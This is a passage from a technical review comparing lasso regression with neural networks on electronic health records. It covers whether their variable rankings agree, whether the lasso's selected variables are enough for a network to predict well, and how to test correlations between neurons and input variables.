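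The two complex models' readmission lists differ more from each other than either does from the lasso's, so the mismatch is not a split between the lasso and deep learning. The SHAP list shares three variables with the lasso's list but only one with the network's. More importantly, each list comes from a different model and a different scoring method. The network might rely on the same variables as the lasso and get a different list from deep Taylor decomposition, or the two models might rely on different variables. Applying one scoring method to all three models would have helped to separate these explanations. The tables also give only one list per model, with no measure of how much each would change if the researchers refitted the models. In *LDAR shows more consistent prognostic performance than other albumin-derived indices*, a study of urinary sepsis, the variable with the lasso's second-largest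 coefficient appeared in only 46% of bootstrap resamples, so some of the mismatch could easily come from instability in the lasso.

Some of the mismatch also disappears if we group columns by what they measure. In the deterioration data, the lasso kept the counts of systolic pressure and respiratory rate measurements, while the network's list has the number of measured events and the number of recorded vital signs. All four seem to reflect how closely the nurses were watching the patient. If we merge them into one item, each list has four items, two of which appear in both. This overlap is only suggestive because we grouped the columns after seeing the lists.

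The experts, who were senior health administrators, gave yet another ordering. They had named previous inpatient visits, previous emergency visits, age, socioeconomic status and a stay of more than a day as predictors of readmission. The lasso's top five included one of these. Brankovic and colleagues count at least three in each of the other lists, although the count for SHAP depends on accepting length of stay and "planned the same day" as versions of a stay of more than a day. They found the lasso's result surprising because clinicians trust regression most, and suggested that the children's hospital might be an unusual case.

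### Changing the model or the method, one at a time

A few studies vary only the model or only the explanation method, though mostly with tree models instead of networks. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared explainers on decision-tree models for diagnosing heart disease. SHAP and TI agreed on the top ten variables, but LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each patient, ranked the top variables differently.

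The larger and older study is *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records*, by La Cava, Bauer and colleagues (2019). They predicted seven diagnoses from 147 variables in the records of 899,128 patients from Geisinger, an American health system, using a penalised logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees. The permutation scores of the two tree models agreed closely, with a reported $R^2$ of 0.95. The logistic coefficients agreed much less with the scores from the forest (0.37) and the boosted trees (0.34).

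Scoring both models with the same method did not close this gap. When La Cava and colleagues also applied permutation to the logistic regression, the resulting scores had an agreement of 0.81 with the model's own coefficients but at most 0.55 with any other score. They suggest that the regression's ranking was less informative about the diseases because it predicted less well than the trees, and that its coefficients compensate for one another when columns are correlated. Many columns in the table were correlated, including haemoglobin, haematocrit and red cell count. The trees may also have used curves and interactions that no linear model can represent. The study had no neural network, so it shows only that a linear and a non-linear model can rank the same hospital columns very differently under the same method.

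*Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy* reports much better agreement. Logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees ranked the same six variables highest, led by microcalcifications, low brightness on ultrasound and age. The regression and the forest put all six in the same order. SHAP values for the regression had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its ranking by coefficients, so changing the importance measure reduced agreement even within the same model. Using SHAP for both models raised the correlation between the regression and the boosted trees from 0.77 to 0.88, but barely changed the correlation between the regression and the forest (0.71 and 0.69).

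The best recent evidence from very large sets of records comes from British general practice. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) trained a lasso, a random forest and a network on 570,125 patients aged 65 or over to predict emergency admission within a year. The lasso kept 548 coefficients from a table of 190 conditions, 802 types of prescription and 19 demographic columns. Permutation importance ranked being housebound first and oral anticoagulants second in both the lasso and the forest. The forest's top ten also included dementia and atrial fibrillation, while the lasso's top ten included no diagnoses.

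Aslam and colleagues conclude that the forest captures some diagnosis-specific risk that the lasso captures less well because it is linear. That may be right for dementia. Atrial fibrillation is a weaker example, because it is one of the main reasons for prescribing an anticoagulant, and the lasso already ranked anticoagulants second. The two models may be using much of the same information from different columns.

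The study also shows that the scoring method can change the ranking when the model stays the same. SHAP ranked age first for both the lasso and the forest, above the variables that permutation had ranked highest. Age is the only continuous column in that table, so the difference is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which SHAP favours continuous variables over rare codes.

The researchers did not rank the network's variables. *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction* found a large overlap between the top 20 variables of a lasso and those of boosted trees, but it did not include a network. So the recent comparisons on large sets of records provide more evidence about lassos and trees than about lassos and networks.

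### Strong predictors and weak ones

The obvious explanation for these mixed results is that a few strong predictors stand out in any competent model, while the order of the weak ones is mostly noise. The thyroid study fits this well, since the regression and the forest ranked the top six variables identically but had an overall rank correlation of only 0.71, so all of their disagreement lay below sixth place. The reported p-value implies about 14 variables. If that is right, the two models agreed on the order of the remaining eight no more than would be expected by chance.

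A comparison on stroke patients in Berlin, which included an MLP, found a similar result. The researchers used seven variables to predict disability after three months for 314 patients. They ranked the variables using deep Taylor decomposition for the MLP, SHAP for boosted trees, and coefficients for three logistic models, one of them a lasso. The lasso and the MLP predicted about equally well, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.81. Age and the initial severity of the stroke were among the most important variables in both models. Diabetes also had high importance in both, which the researchers had not expected. The clearest difference was that sex had high importance in the logistic models but not in the MLP.

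The researchers judged the correlations between the variables negligible, but the other six variables together predicted nearly half the variance in sex, so overlap may explain part of that difference. Sampling noise is another likely cause. Only 88 patients had a bad outcome, so each model trained on about 140 people after the researchers set aside a fifth of the data and balanced the two groups.

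Noise can easily reorder the lower ranks, as a rough calculation shows. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of a standardised coefficient is about 0.03 in the linear setting used earlier. Variables with true effects of 0.50 and 0.20 will almost never swap places, but those with true effects of 0.12 and 0.10 will be in different orders in two independent samples more than 40% of the time, even if the analyst fits the same model to both. A lasso and a network can therefore disagree at least this much about weak variables even if they are able to learn the same things.

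The same pattern appears when researchers compare networks across splits of the same data. Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, trained networks on an artificial task with 50 columns, two of which jointly determined the outcome. Every attribution method they tried found both columns in every split. The rank correlation between splits was still near zero because it mostly reflected the random ordering of the other 48 columns. A low rank correlation over a whole table may therefore occur even when the rankings agree on which columns determine the outcome.

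However, noise is a poor explanation for the disagreement in the British records, because standard errors with 570,125 patients are about 24 times smaller than with 1,000. Differences too small to detect in a small hospital's data become clear here. Any remaining disagreement must come mainly from the models, the scoring method or the overlap between columns.

A strong predictor can drop in the ranking when another variable carries nearly the same information. Suppose haemoglobin and haematocrit are near-duplicates with a joint effect of 0.40, and age has an effect of 0.30. A lasso may give all 0.40 to haemoglobin, which then ranks first. In a network, weight decay favours splitting the effect into 0.20 for each, which puts age first. The two models make nearly the same predictions for every patient, yet their first-ranked variables differ. Adding the pair's scores before ranking would put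 the blood measure first in both models. The models are therefore likely to agree on strong predictors that also have no close substitute in the table.

The Queensland deterioration data still don't fit this account well. Level of consciousness, which doctors take very seriously, ranked first for the network but is missing from the lasso's top five, and nothing on the lasso's list is an obvious substitute for it. Its effect may be far from linear, or deep Taylor decomposition may favour it, but the published lists aren't enough to tell which.

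### A small table where three models agree

The clearest agreement between a lasso and an MLP comes from a much easier setting. Schlegel trained both, along with a neural additive model, for a course at ETH Zurich. The data came from a public Kaggle table that merges several older heart disease studies, not from an extract of a hospital's records. The training set had 734 patients and 11 clinical variables.

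All three models ranked the slope of the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace, highest. A flat slope during exercise suggests that the heart muscle is short of blood. Chest pain classed as "asymptomatic" and depression of the ST segment during exercise also ranked near the top in each model. The models performed about equally well, with differences that Schlegel puts within statistical noise. This is close to a best case for agreement, because there were so few variables and cardiologists chose some of them decades ago as indicators of heart disease.

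The MLP and the lasso could both rank cholesterol highly but use it differently, and this would still count as agreement in a tally of shared variables. In this table, a cholesterol of zero means that nobody recorded the value, and most patients with a zero had heart disease. SHAP values for two diseased patients suggest that the MLP treated a very low reading as a strong sign of disease. The additive model's curve has a sharp spike in risk at zero, stays fairly flat over normal values and rises slightly at very high ones. A lasso with a single cholesterol column can only fit a straight line, so it can raise the predicted risk at zero only by lowering it for patients with high measured cholesterol, even though high cholesterol actually increases risk.

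Some recent hospital studies offer only limited further support because their networks were given variables that had already been selected. In *Head-to-head comparison of glucose-to-albumin ratio against five albumin-derived indices*, a study of brain haemorrhage in intensive care, the MLP's top two variables by SHAP were also the lasso's top two, in the same order. That would happen by chance about once in 56 tries, so it is some evidence of agreement. But the MLP received only the eight variables that the lasso had selected from 28, so the result doesn't show whether the network would have relied on any of the other 20. In *Explainable Machine Learning for the Early Clinical Detection of Ovarian Cancer*, SHAP ranked age and two tumour markers highest for the deep network, which matches clinical expectations, but that network's input had also been through variable selection.

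### Doctors as the reference

When a lasso and a network disagree, one option is to ask doctors which is right. *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* (2020) consulted doctors about CLOUT, a recurrent network that reads a patient's hospital visits in sequence. CLOUT predicted death for 7,537 patients in MIMIC-III with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.82 for a logistic regression. The regression used a squared penalty, which, unlike a lasso penalty, does not select variables.

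The researchers ranked the network's variables by ablation and the regression's by weight. Five physicians, who did not know the rankings, scored 30 diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results from 1 to 5 for clinical relevance. The main result concerns the 12 that came from the record of one randomly chosen patient. For these, the average correlation with a physician's scores was 0.58 for the network and 0.52 for the regression, and the average correlation between physicians was about 0.71.

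According to the paper's abstract, physicians agreed significantly more with the network than with the regression, but the reported test compares the physicians' agreement among themselves with their agreement with the regression (P = 0.04). The same test with the network in place of the regression showed no significant difference. A gap of 0.06 on a dozen items from one patient is too small to favour either model, and it shrank to 0.03 when the researchers averaged the physicians' scores first. On the 18 items chosen to represent the whole population, the network's correlations with the physicians were negative for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. The researchers attribute this to severe but rare conditions.

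In a master's thesis on the same database, *A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making*, Dingle (2023) compared linear coefficients with SHAP values from several networks and consulted a panel of clinicians. Both kinds of model prioritized clinically relevant variables, and the better-performing models did so more. This is reassuring, but it is weaker than evidence that the lists match, because many different lists can all be clinically relevant.

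### Agreement on a misleading association

Two models can also agree and both endanger patients. In the pneumonia project described earlier, Caruana and colleagues believed that the neural networks had learned the same misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death as the logistic regression. If they had learned it with the same strength, feature agreement, rank agreement and sign agreement would all be perfect for asthma. Either model would still have recommended sending home patients with asthma, whose death rate was low because they received intensive care. Both kinds of model learn from the same records, which contain the effects of treatment as well as disease.

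Asking doctors to score relevance might not reveal that a model has the direction of an effect wrong. A physician could reasonably give asthma a 5 out of 5 for relevance to death from pneumonia, and a ranking by absolute effect size would also place it high, but neither score includes direction.

A variable can help predict an outcome without causing it. CLOUT gave high risk scores to patients with a prescription for a scopolamine patch, which doctors use to reduce airway secretions in people who are dying. The patch predicts death well, but withholding it wouldn't prevent any deaths. In Aslam and colleagues' lasso, missing information on ethnicity was among the ten most important variables for emergency admission. In *Ensemble Deep Learning Models for Early Detection of Meningitis in ICU* (2025), the variable with the largest average absolute SHAP value was coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing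 of the heart's arteries that doesn't cause meningitis. The code may mark patients admitted for heart trouble, in which case it would lower the predicted probability of meningitis. The average doesn't show whether it does, because absolute values leave out the direction of the effect.

Brankovic and colleagues propose three conditions for trusting such explanations: sufficiently different methods should identify the same influential variables, changes in the inputs should change the output in a clinically appropriate way, and the model's predictions should match real outcomes. The asthma pattern could meet the first condition, and could meet the third as long as asthmatics keep going to intensive care. It fails the second because adding asthma to a patient's record lowers the predicted risk, while a doctor deciding whether to send that patient home needs to know the risk without intensive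 care.

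## Are the selected variables enough for a network to predict well?

An analyst can test whether the selected set $S$ is enough by training one network on every column of a hospital table and a second on only the columns in $S$, then comparing their AUCs on new patients. If the second network does nearly as well, $S$ contains most of the information that the first one needed, even if their internal representations differ. Near-duplicate columns distort this test less than they distort a comparison of rankings, because a network trained without haematocrit can use haemoglobin instead with almost no loss in AUC.

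Comparing the lasso with a network that received every column partly answers this question without training the second network. The lasso uses only $S$, and an MLP that receives $S$ can represent any linear function of it. So if the lasso predicts as well as the network that received every column, $S$ is enough to match that network. If the network predicts better, the result is ambiguous, because it may be using columns outside $S$ or using the columns in $S$ non-linearly.

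### Lasso against network on full tables

*Neural networks versus Logistic regression for 30 days all-cause readmission prediction* (Allam, Nagy and colleagues, 2018) used insurance claims from 272,778 American heart failure patients. Of these patients, 16.6% were readmitted within 30 days of their last heart failure stay. The best of many networks was a recurrent one, which reads a patient's hospital stays in order, with an added layer that predicts the outcomes of successive stays jointly. Its AUC was 0.642, compared with 0.643 for the lasso. An MLP given only the latest stay scored 0.628.

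The comparison slightly favoured the lasso. Allam and colleagues tuned it on the whole training set, but chose the networks' designs using 30% of the training data from one of five splits. They also gave the regression a summary of each patient's earlier stays. Selecting variables made little difference to the linear model, since logistic regression with a squared penalty, which keeps every column, scored 0.637.

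*Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models* (2024) found a clearer advantage for the lasso. The researchers trained models on 339,513 discharges from 38 hospitals and tested them on 118,074 discharges from the following year, 6.4% of which were followed by an unplanned readmission within 30 days.

| Study | Input | Lasso AUC | Network AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allam and colleagues | Insurance claims | 0.643 | 0.642 (recurrent), 0.628 (MLP) |
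| *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models* | 102 common variables | 0.720 | 0.664 |
| *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models* | 1,543 variables, including blood tests | 0.755 | 0.720 |

In all three rows, the variables that the lasso kept were enough to match or beat the network. They may not be enough to match every model. Boosted trees scored 0.764 on the widest table, slightly above the lasso, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

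In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an L1-penalised logistic regression, boosted trees, a ResNet and a transformer (a network that learns which parts of its input to combine) to predict dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder. They used six databases from the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea for training, and tested the models on patients from eleven databases. The dementia cohorts ranged from 54,723 people with 587 cases to 7.8 million people with 306,923 cases.

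On held-out patients from the same database, the four methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). This is limited evidence that they predict equally well, because some cohorts had very few cases, including a lung cancer cohort with only 21. On patients from other databases, the regression and the trees predicted significantly better than the two networks, but the difference was not significant for models trained on the two largest databases (p = 0.63). Learning curves for dementia fit this pattern, with the networks needing many more cases to reach roughly the same performance.

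The design of these tables may explain why the networks caught up with the linear models but did not beat them. John and colleagues used yes-or-no columns for diagnoses and prescriptions, plus age, sex and a score for other illnesses. A yes-or-no column can't have a U-shaped effect, so outside age and the illness score, a network could gain only from interactions. By contrast, the networks clearly predicted better in the pneumonia project and in the intensive care data described earlier, where the tables were small and included many measurements.

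Networks sometimes outperform simpler models on records from general practice too. Fridgeirsson, Sontag and Rijnbeek (2023), in *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records*, found that deep models raised the AUC by up to 0.025 over logistic regression and boosted trees, although the simpler models were competitive on average.

### Equal accuracy from different variables

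Two models can have the same AUC without sharing any variables. Suppose age and visit count are independent, have the same distribution and affect readmission equally. A model that uses only age will then have the same AUC as one that uses only visit count, but their predictions for individual patients will be unrelated. The lasso's success therefore doesn't show which variables the network used.

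Allam and colleagues compared the most important variables in their two best models, a lasso and a neural network. They ranked the lasso's variables by coefficient and the network's by how much the predicted probability changed when they switched a variable on or off. For the top 100 variables that raised the risk, the average Jaccard index between the two models was 0.51, so the lists shared about 68 variables. For variables that lowered the risk, the index was 0.55, or about 71 shared. The models' AUCs differed by 0.001, even though nearly a third of each list was missing from the other.

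Some of that mismatch probably has nothing to do with the networks. The two models had different scoring methods, and the study does not report how well two lassos fitted to different patients would agree. In the opioid data described earlier, two elastic nets fitted to different resamples shared only about 82 of their top 100 codes.

A more direct check is to compare the two models' predictions patient by patient. If averaging the predictions gives a clearly higher AUC than either model has alone, each model contains information that the other lacks.

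### An MLP restricted to the lasso's columns

The most detailed experiment that restricts a network's input uses no medical data. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) took twelve tables of numbers on subjects such as house prices, forest cover and eye movements. They added columns until half or three quarters of each table was extraneous. The added columns were random noise, products of two original columns, or corrupted copies of original columns. Each corrupted copy was the average of an original column and noise with the same standard deviation, so it has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original and resembles the overlapping laboratory tests in a hospital table.

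Each selection method ranked the columns of the enlarged table. The researchers then trained an MLP on the top $k$ columns, where $k$ was the number of columns in the original table. They tuned the selection method and the MLP together over 100 trials and repeated the final training from ten random starts.

One method was the lasso, with columns ranked by the size of their coefficients. Another was the team's own Deep Lasso, which trains a network while penalising its sensitivity to each column:

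$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha L+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial X^{(j)}}\right\|_2 .$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the training loss, $X^{(j)}$ is column $j$ of the table, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between fit and penalty. The norm for a column is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives of the loss with respect to each entry in that column. A column that the network ignores contributes zero. After training, the same norm serves as the column's importance score.

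Cherepanova and colleagues prove that this penalty reduces to the lasso's in linear regression, provided that it applies to the model's output instead of its loss. The output for row $i$ is $b+\sum_j w_jx_{ij}$, which changes at the rate $w_j$ when $x_{ij}$ changes and does not depend on any other row. With $N$ rows, the norm for column $j$ is $\sqrt{Nw_j^2}=\sqrt N\,|w_j|$. Summing over the columns gives

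$$\sqrt N\sum_{j=1}^{p}|w_j|,$$

which is the L1 penalty multiplied by a constant.

The version they used in practice penalises the gradient of the loss, which for a linear model is also close to the lasso. If $L$ is the mean squared error and $r$ is the list of residuals, the penalty is $\tfrac2N\|r\|_2\sum_j|w_j|$. It weakens as the fit improves, but unless the fit is perfect, every solution is also a lasso solution for some penalty strength.

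Penalizing the gradient of a network's output is useful because the penalty depends only on the function the network computes, not on its wiring. The four-neuron and two-neuron networks in the first section both compute $0.9x_1+0.5x_2$, so their penalties would be equal, even though age and visits are separately decodable in only one of them.

The table gives average ranks over the twelve datasets for MLPs trained on each choice of columns. Each setting had nine or ten choices, and a lower rank is better.

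| Extraneous columns | No selection | Lasso's columns | Deep Lasso's columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 50% | 8.08 | 5.91 | 2.33 |
| Random noise, 75% | 7.41 | 4.33 | 2.33 |
| Corrupted copies, 50% | 8.00 | 5.42 | 2.58 |
| Corrupted copies, 75% | 7.58 | 5.00 | 1.42 |
| Products, 50% | 4.50 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Products, 75% | 4.92 | 3.67 | 2.17 |

The lasso's columns ranked above no selection in five of the six settings, and Deep Lasso's ranked above the lasso's in all six. The differences in accuracy were often small. On simulated particle physics data with 50% random noise, for example, the MLP classified 79.8% of cases correctly without selection, 81.2% with the lasso's columns and 81.4% with Deep Lasso's.

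Some losses were much larger. In a gesture recognition task where 75% of the columns were products, accuracy was 51.9% with the lasso's columns, 58.2% with Deep Lasso's columns and 59.8% without selection. A network can approximate a product if it has both factors, but it can't generally recover the factors from their product. A list that suits a linear model may therefore leave out columns that a network needs.

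The lasso also did surprisingly badly at the easiest task, filtering out random noise. Testing each column separately for linear association with the outcome produced better lists, with average ranks of 2.66 and 2.50. The lasso likely did worse because it drops original columns that overlap with others, and noise columns then fill the remaining places in a list of fixed length. A hospital analyst would normally accept the shorter list rather than fill those places.

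The benchmark is therefore good evidence that selecting columns helps an MLP when extra columns have been added to the table, but weaker evidence that the selected columns are enough to predict well. On the wider tables, the network without selection was trained with hundreds of added columns, so beating it is easier than matching a network trained on the original table would be.

Restricting a network to fewer variables can also make it predict worse, as it did on the readmission data from 38 hospitals. The network's AUC was 0.056 lower on the smaller table than on the larger one, and the lasso's was 0.035 lower. The smaller table left out both rare codes and blood tests, so these figures don't separate their effects. The researchers also chose the 102 variables because at least 5% of patients had them, whereas a lasso would have chosen variables for how well they predict readmission. Still,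 the network did better with fifteen times as many columns, so the added information outweighed any harm from irrelevant ones. Ng's theorem gives little cause for concern here because the larger table has about 220 training discharges per column.

### Networks that choose their own columns

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, build the lasso into the network. Their model is the sum of a linear part and an ordinary network $g$, so that $f(x)=\sum_j\theta_jx_j+g(x)$. Training solves

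$$\min_{\theta,W}\ L(\theta,W)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\theta_j|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_k|W_{kj}|\le M|\theta_j|\ \text{ for every } j,$$

where $W_{kj}$ is the first-layer weight from variable $j$ to neuron $k$.

If the linear coefficient $\theta_j$ is zero, all the first-layer weights for variable $j$ must also be zero, so the network can't use that variable. With $M=10$, a coefficient of 0.05 allows first-layer weights of up to 0.5. The model is the lasso when $M=0$ and becomes an ordinary network as $M$ grows without limit. For values in between, a variable with a U-shaped effect can still be selected. The model can give it a small linear coefficient, then use the hidden layers to learn the curve and cancel the linear term.

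In a network with rectifier neurons, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the function unchanged. The hidden layers can also take over the linear part, so in principle every $\theta_j$ could shrink almost to zero and still satisfy the constraint without the network dropping any variable. The sparsity must therefore come partly from the training procedure, which starts from a network that uses every column and raises $\lambda$ in small steps.

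The method worked well on a table of Boston house prices to which Lemhadri and colleagues had added 13 columns of noise alongside the 13 real ones. The model with the lowest test error used 13 columns, 12 of them real. The method did less well in the Deep Lasso benchmark, where MLPs trained on the columns it selected had average ranks between 3.83 and 5.16. Those ranks were better than the plain lasso's in four of the six settings and worse than Deep Lasso's in all six.

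The group lasso, a simpler alternative, puts one penalty, $\sqrt{\sum_kW_{kj}^2}$, on all of a variable's first-layer weights, so that they reach zero together. Like the ordinary lasso, it penalizes relevant and irrelevant variables with the same strength, which can lead it to select the wrong ones. The adaptive group lasso corrects for this with a second fit, which divides the penalty on variable $j$ by $c_j^{\gamma}$, where $c_j$ is the size of that variable's group of weights in the first fit and $\gamma$ is positive.

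The diuretic example shows why this helps, using a single coefficient for each variable instead of a group of weights. The first lasso gave each disease a coefficient of 0.86 and the irrelevant diuretic 0.07. With $\gamma=1$, the second fit multiplies the penalty by about 1.17 for the diseases and by 14 for the diuretic. When the diuretic is left out of the model, its covariance with the unexplained part is $1.2\times1.17\lambda=1.4\lambda$. This is below the $14\lambda$ now needed to enter, so the diuretic stays out.

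Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, proved that this procedure finds the true inputs of a network with one hidden layer, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. That proof required a true network with no redundant neurons. In a second paper, *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020), they removed that requirement and extended the result to deep networks. Several conditions remain:

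- The outcome is numerical and equals the output of some network of the chosen shape, plus normal or similarly well-behaved noise.
- The input variables have a positive, continuous probability density over a bounded region, which rules out exact duplicates.
- The activation functions are smooth in a strong sense (analytic). The hyperbolic tangent qualifies, but the rectifier does not, because of its corner at zero.
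- The weights stay within fixed limits, and the network does not grow with the sample.
- Both penalties shrink at suitable rates as the sample grows, and both fits find the best possible value of their objective.

The fixed limits on the weights close the rescaling loophole. The density condition is the hardest to meet on a hospital table. A diagnosis code takes only the values 0 and 1, so it has no density, and neither does a laboratory column in which thousands of patients share one filled-in value. When a condition is broken, the method may still work, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem also doesn't specify how many patients are enough. In the benchmark, the adaptive version ranked ahead of a plain first-layer group lasso in five of the six settings, but Deep Lasso ranked ahead of both in all six.

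*DeepSelective* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that selects variables and is designed for health records. A gate assigns each column a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and keeps the smallest group of columns whose total is at least 0.5. If five columns had probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, it would keep the first two. During training, a controller adjusts how sharply the gate concentrates its probabilities. The selected columns then go to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A third module aligns the compressed version with the selected columns.

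The researchers report that DeepSelective predicts more accurately and is easier to interpret. An accuracy gain for the whole system would not show that the gate's selection caused it, because the autoencoder and the alignment could each contribute. An autoencoder does not guarantee better predictions, as the heart failure study described earlier showed for a linear model. The autoencoder also mixes the selected columns, so neurons may not track the selected inputs even when there are few of them.

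### Training the network to imitate the lasso first

All of these methods restrict which columns a network can use. *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation* (Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues, 2020) leaves every column available and instead changes the network's starting point. It first trains a deep network to imitate a lasso, then trains it on the real outcomes. This is called reverse distillation because in ordinary distillation a simple model learns to imitate a complex one.

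The study used insurance claims from 121,593 people in Medicare Advantage, a form of American health insurance mainly for older people. The vocabulary had 37,004 codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and medical specialties. The lasso's inputs were 185,020 yes-or-no columns, which recorded whether each code appeared in each of five time windows before the prediction date. The deep network was a transformer that read up to 512 of a patient's visits and their dates.

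If the lasso gives a patient probability $q$ and the network gives $f$, the loss in the imitation stage is

$$-c\,q\log f-(1-q)\log(1-f).$$

The weight $c$ is the number of patients without the outcome divided by the number with it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{f}{1-f}=c\,\frac{q}{1-q},$$

so a perfect imitator adds the constant $\log c$ to the lasso's log-odds for every patient. If 5% of patients have the outcome, $c$ is 19, and a lasso probability of 5% becomes a network output of 50%. The order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, is the same as the lasso's.

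In the second stage, Kodialam and colleagues included an optional term to keep the network close to the lasso, but cross-validation set its weight to zero every time. Any lasting benefit therefore came only from the network's starting point.

They report statistically significant gains over strong baselines in predicting death within six months, surgery and hospitalisation. The same network did worse when trained without the imitation stage, which they identify as a main reason for the gains. They also prove that their type of network can reproduce a lasso of this kind exactly if parts of the network are infinitely wide. If a finite version can come close, the network trained without imitation probably did worse because training failed to find a good function that it could represent.

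This may be because the lasso's probabilities are a clearer signal than the outcomes. A patient with a 10% risk of death usually survives, so a single outcome carries little information about that patient's risk. The lasso has averaged over many similar patients and discarded most of the codes. Kodialam and colleagues describe the effect as a soft form of feature selection, because the network starts out relying on the lasso's variables but can still use others.

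Fridgeirsson and colleagues tried reverse distillation on their general practice database. They measured clinical utility, which weighs the benefit of treating patients who need it against the harm of treating those who don't. The transformer with reverse distillation had the highest utility over most decision thresholds for two of their three prediction problems. David Sontag co-wrote both studies, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

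Neither result shows whether the lasso's variables are enough. A network that improves on the lasso after imitating it could be using codes that the lasso dropped, or making better use of the timing and combinations of the codes that the lasso kept. Training the same transformer on only the selected codes, with the same imitation stage, would distinguish the two.

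## How is the correlation between neurons and input variables tested?

An analyst can test whether any neuron tracks a variable by correlating each neuron's activation with each column of the table. The correlations are hard to interpret because even a network with random weights produces sizeable ones, and they may all be small in a network that encodes every variable perfectly.

### The procedure

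Suppose an analyst has an MLP and a lasso trained on the same patients.

1. Write down the selected set $S$, and any groups of near-duplicate columns, before looking at the neurons.
2. Run held-out patients through the network and record each neuron's activation $h_{ik}$ for patient $i$ and neuron $k$. Drop neurons that give the same value for every patient, because they have no correlation with anything.
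3. Correlate every neuron $k$ with every input variable $j$:

$$r_{kj}=\frac{\sum_i (h_{ik}-\bar h_k)(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_{ik}-\bar h_k)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2}}.$$

4. For each variable, find the best match, $b_j=\max_k|r_{kj}|$. The absolute value is there because a neuron that falls as age rises tracks age as well as one that rises with it.
5. To avoid rewarding lucky neurons, pick the best neuron on half of the held-out patients and measure its correlation on the other half.
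6. Compare the best matches of the selected variables with those of discarded variables that have similar variance and prevalence.

The matching in step 6 prevents a false positive. If the inputs are independent and a neuron simply adds them up, its correlation with variable $j$ is

$$\frac{W_{kj}s_j}{\sqrt{\sum_l W_{kl}^2s_l^2}},$$

where $s_j$ is the variable's standard deviation. A diagnosis code that 1% of patients have has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so with equal weights a laboratory value with a standard deviation of 1 gets ten times the correlation. Without standardisation, the lasso's penalty also favours the laboratory value. The selected variables would then have better matches than the discarded ones even in a network that had learned nothing.

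Standardising the columns equalises their variance, but prevalence may still matter. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained MLPs to predict several properties of 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each property. Properties present in 10% of the examples accounted for less of the last hidden layer's variance than equally simple ones present in 50%, although the networks predicted both perfectly.

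### The controls

The most important control is to take the same measurements on the network before training. If a variable's strongest correlation with any neuron rises after training, that is evidence of learning. A larger rise for the variables the lasso selected than for their matched counterparts is evidence of agreement with the lasso.

To measure how much of the rise comes from training itself, the analyst can train a second network with the outcomes randomly reassigned among the training patients. Shuffling keeps the correlations between columns but removes their relation to readmission. The second network should train for as many steps as the real one, because early stopping would end its run almost immediately. It can lower its training loss only by memorising patients, so the comparison is not neutral. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered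 Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites experiments in which networks trained on shuffled labels relied more heavily on individual neurons.

The analyst also needs to train networks with several random seeds and treat each network as one observation, because neurons from the same training run are not independent. Neuron 17 in one network has no counterpart in another, so the analyst should average $b_j$ across seeds. Lampinen and colleagues used 32 seeds for the result on prevalence.

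Finally, 100 variables and 512 neurons give 51,200 correlations to test. In a sample of 10,000 patients, the usual 5% cutoff for a single correlation is about 0.02, and about 2,560 pairs would pass it by chance if no neuron were related to any variable. Dividing the 5% by the number of pairs raises the correlation cutoff to about 0.05. Another option is to shuffle the patients' rows in the input table, recompute all the correlations, record the largest, and repeat. Unlike division, this accounts for correlations among the neurons and among the variables.

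### High correlations without tracking

Suppose standardised haemoglobin, $x_1$, and haematocrit, $x_2$, have a correlation of 0.9, and a neuron computes $h=x_2$ with no weight on haemoglobin at all. Its correlation with haemoglobin is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(h,x_1)=\mathrm{Corr}(x_2,x_1)=0.9.$$

If the lasso happened to keep haemoglobin and drop haematocrit, the analyst would report a neuron that is strongly correlated with a selected variable, even though the neuron never receives haemoglobin as an input.

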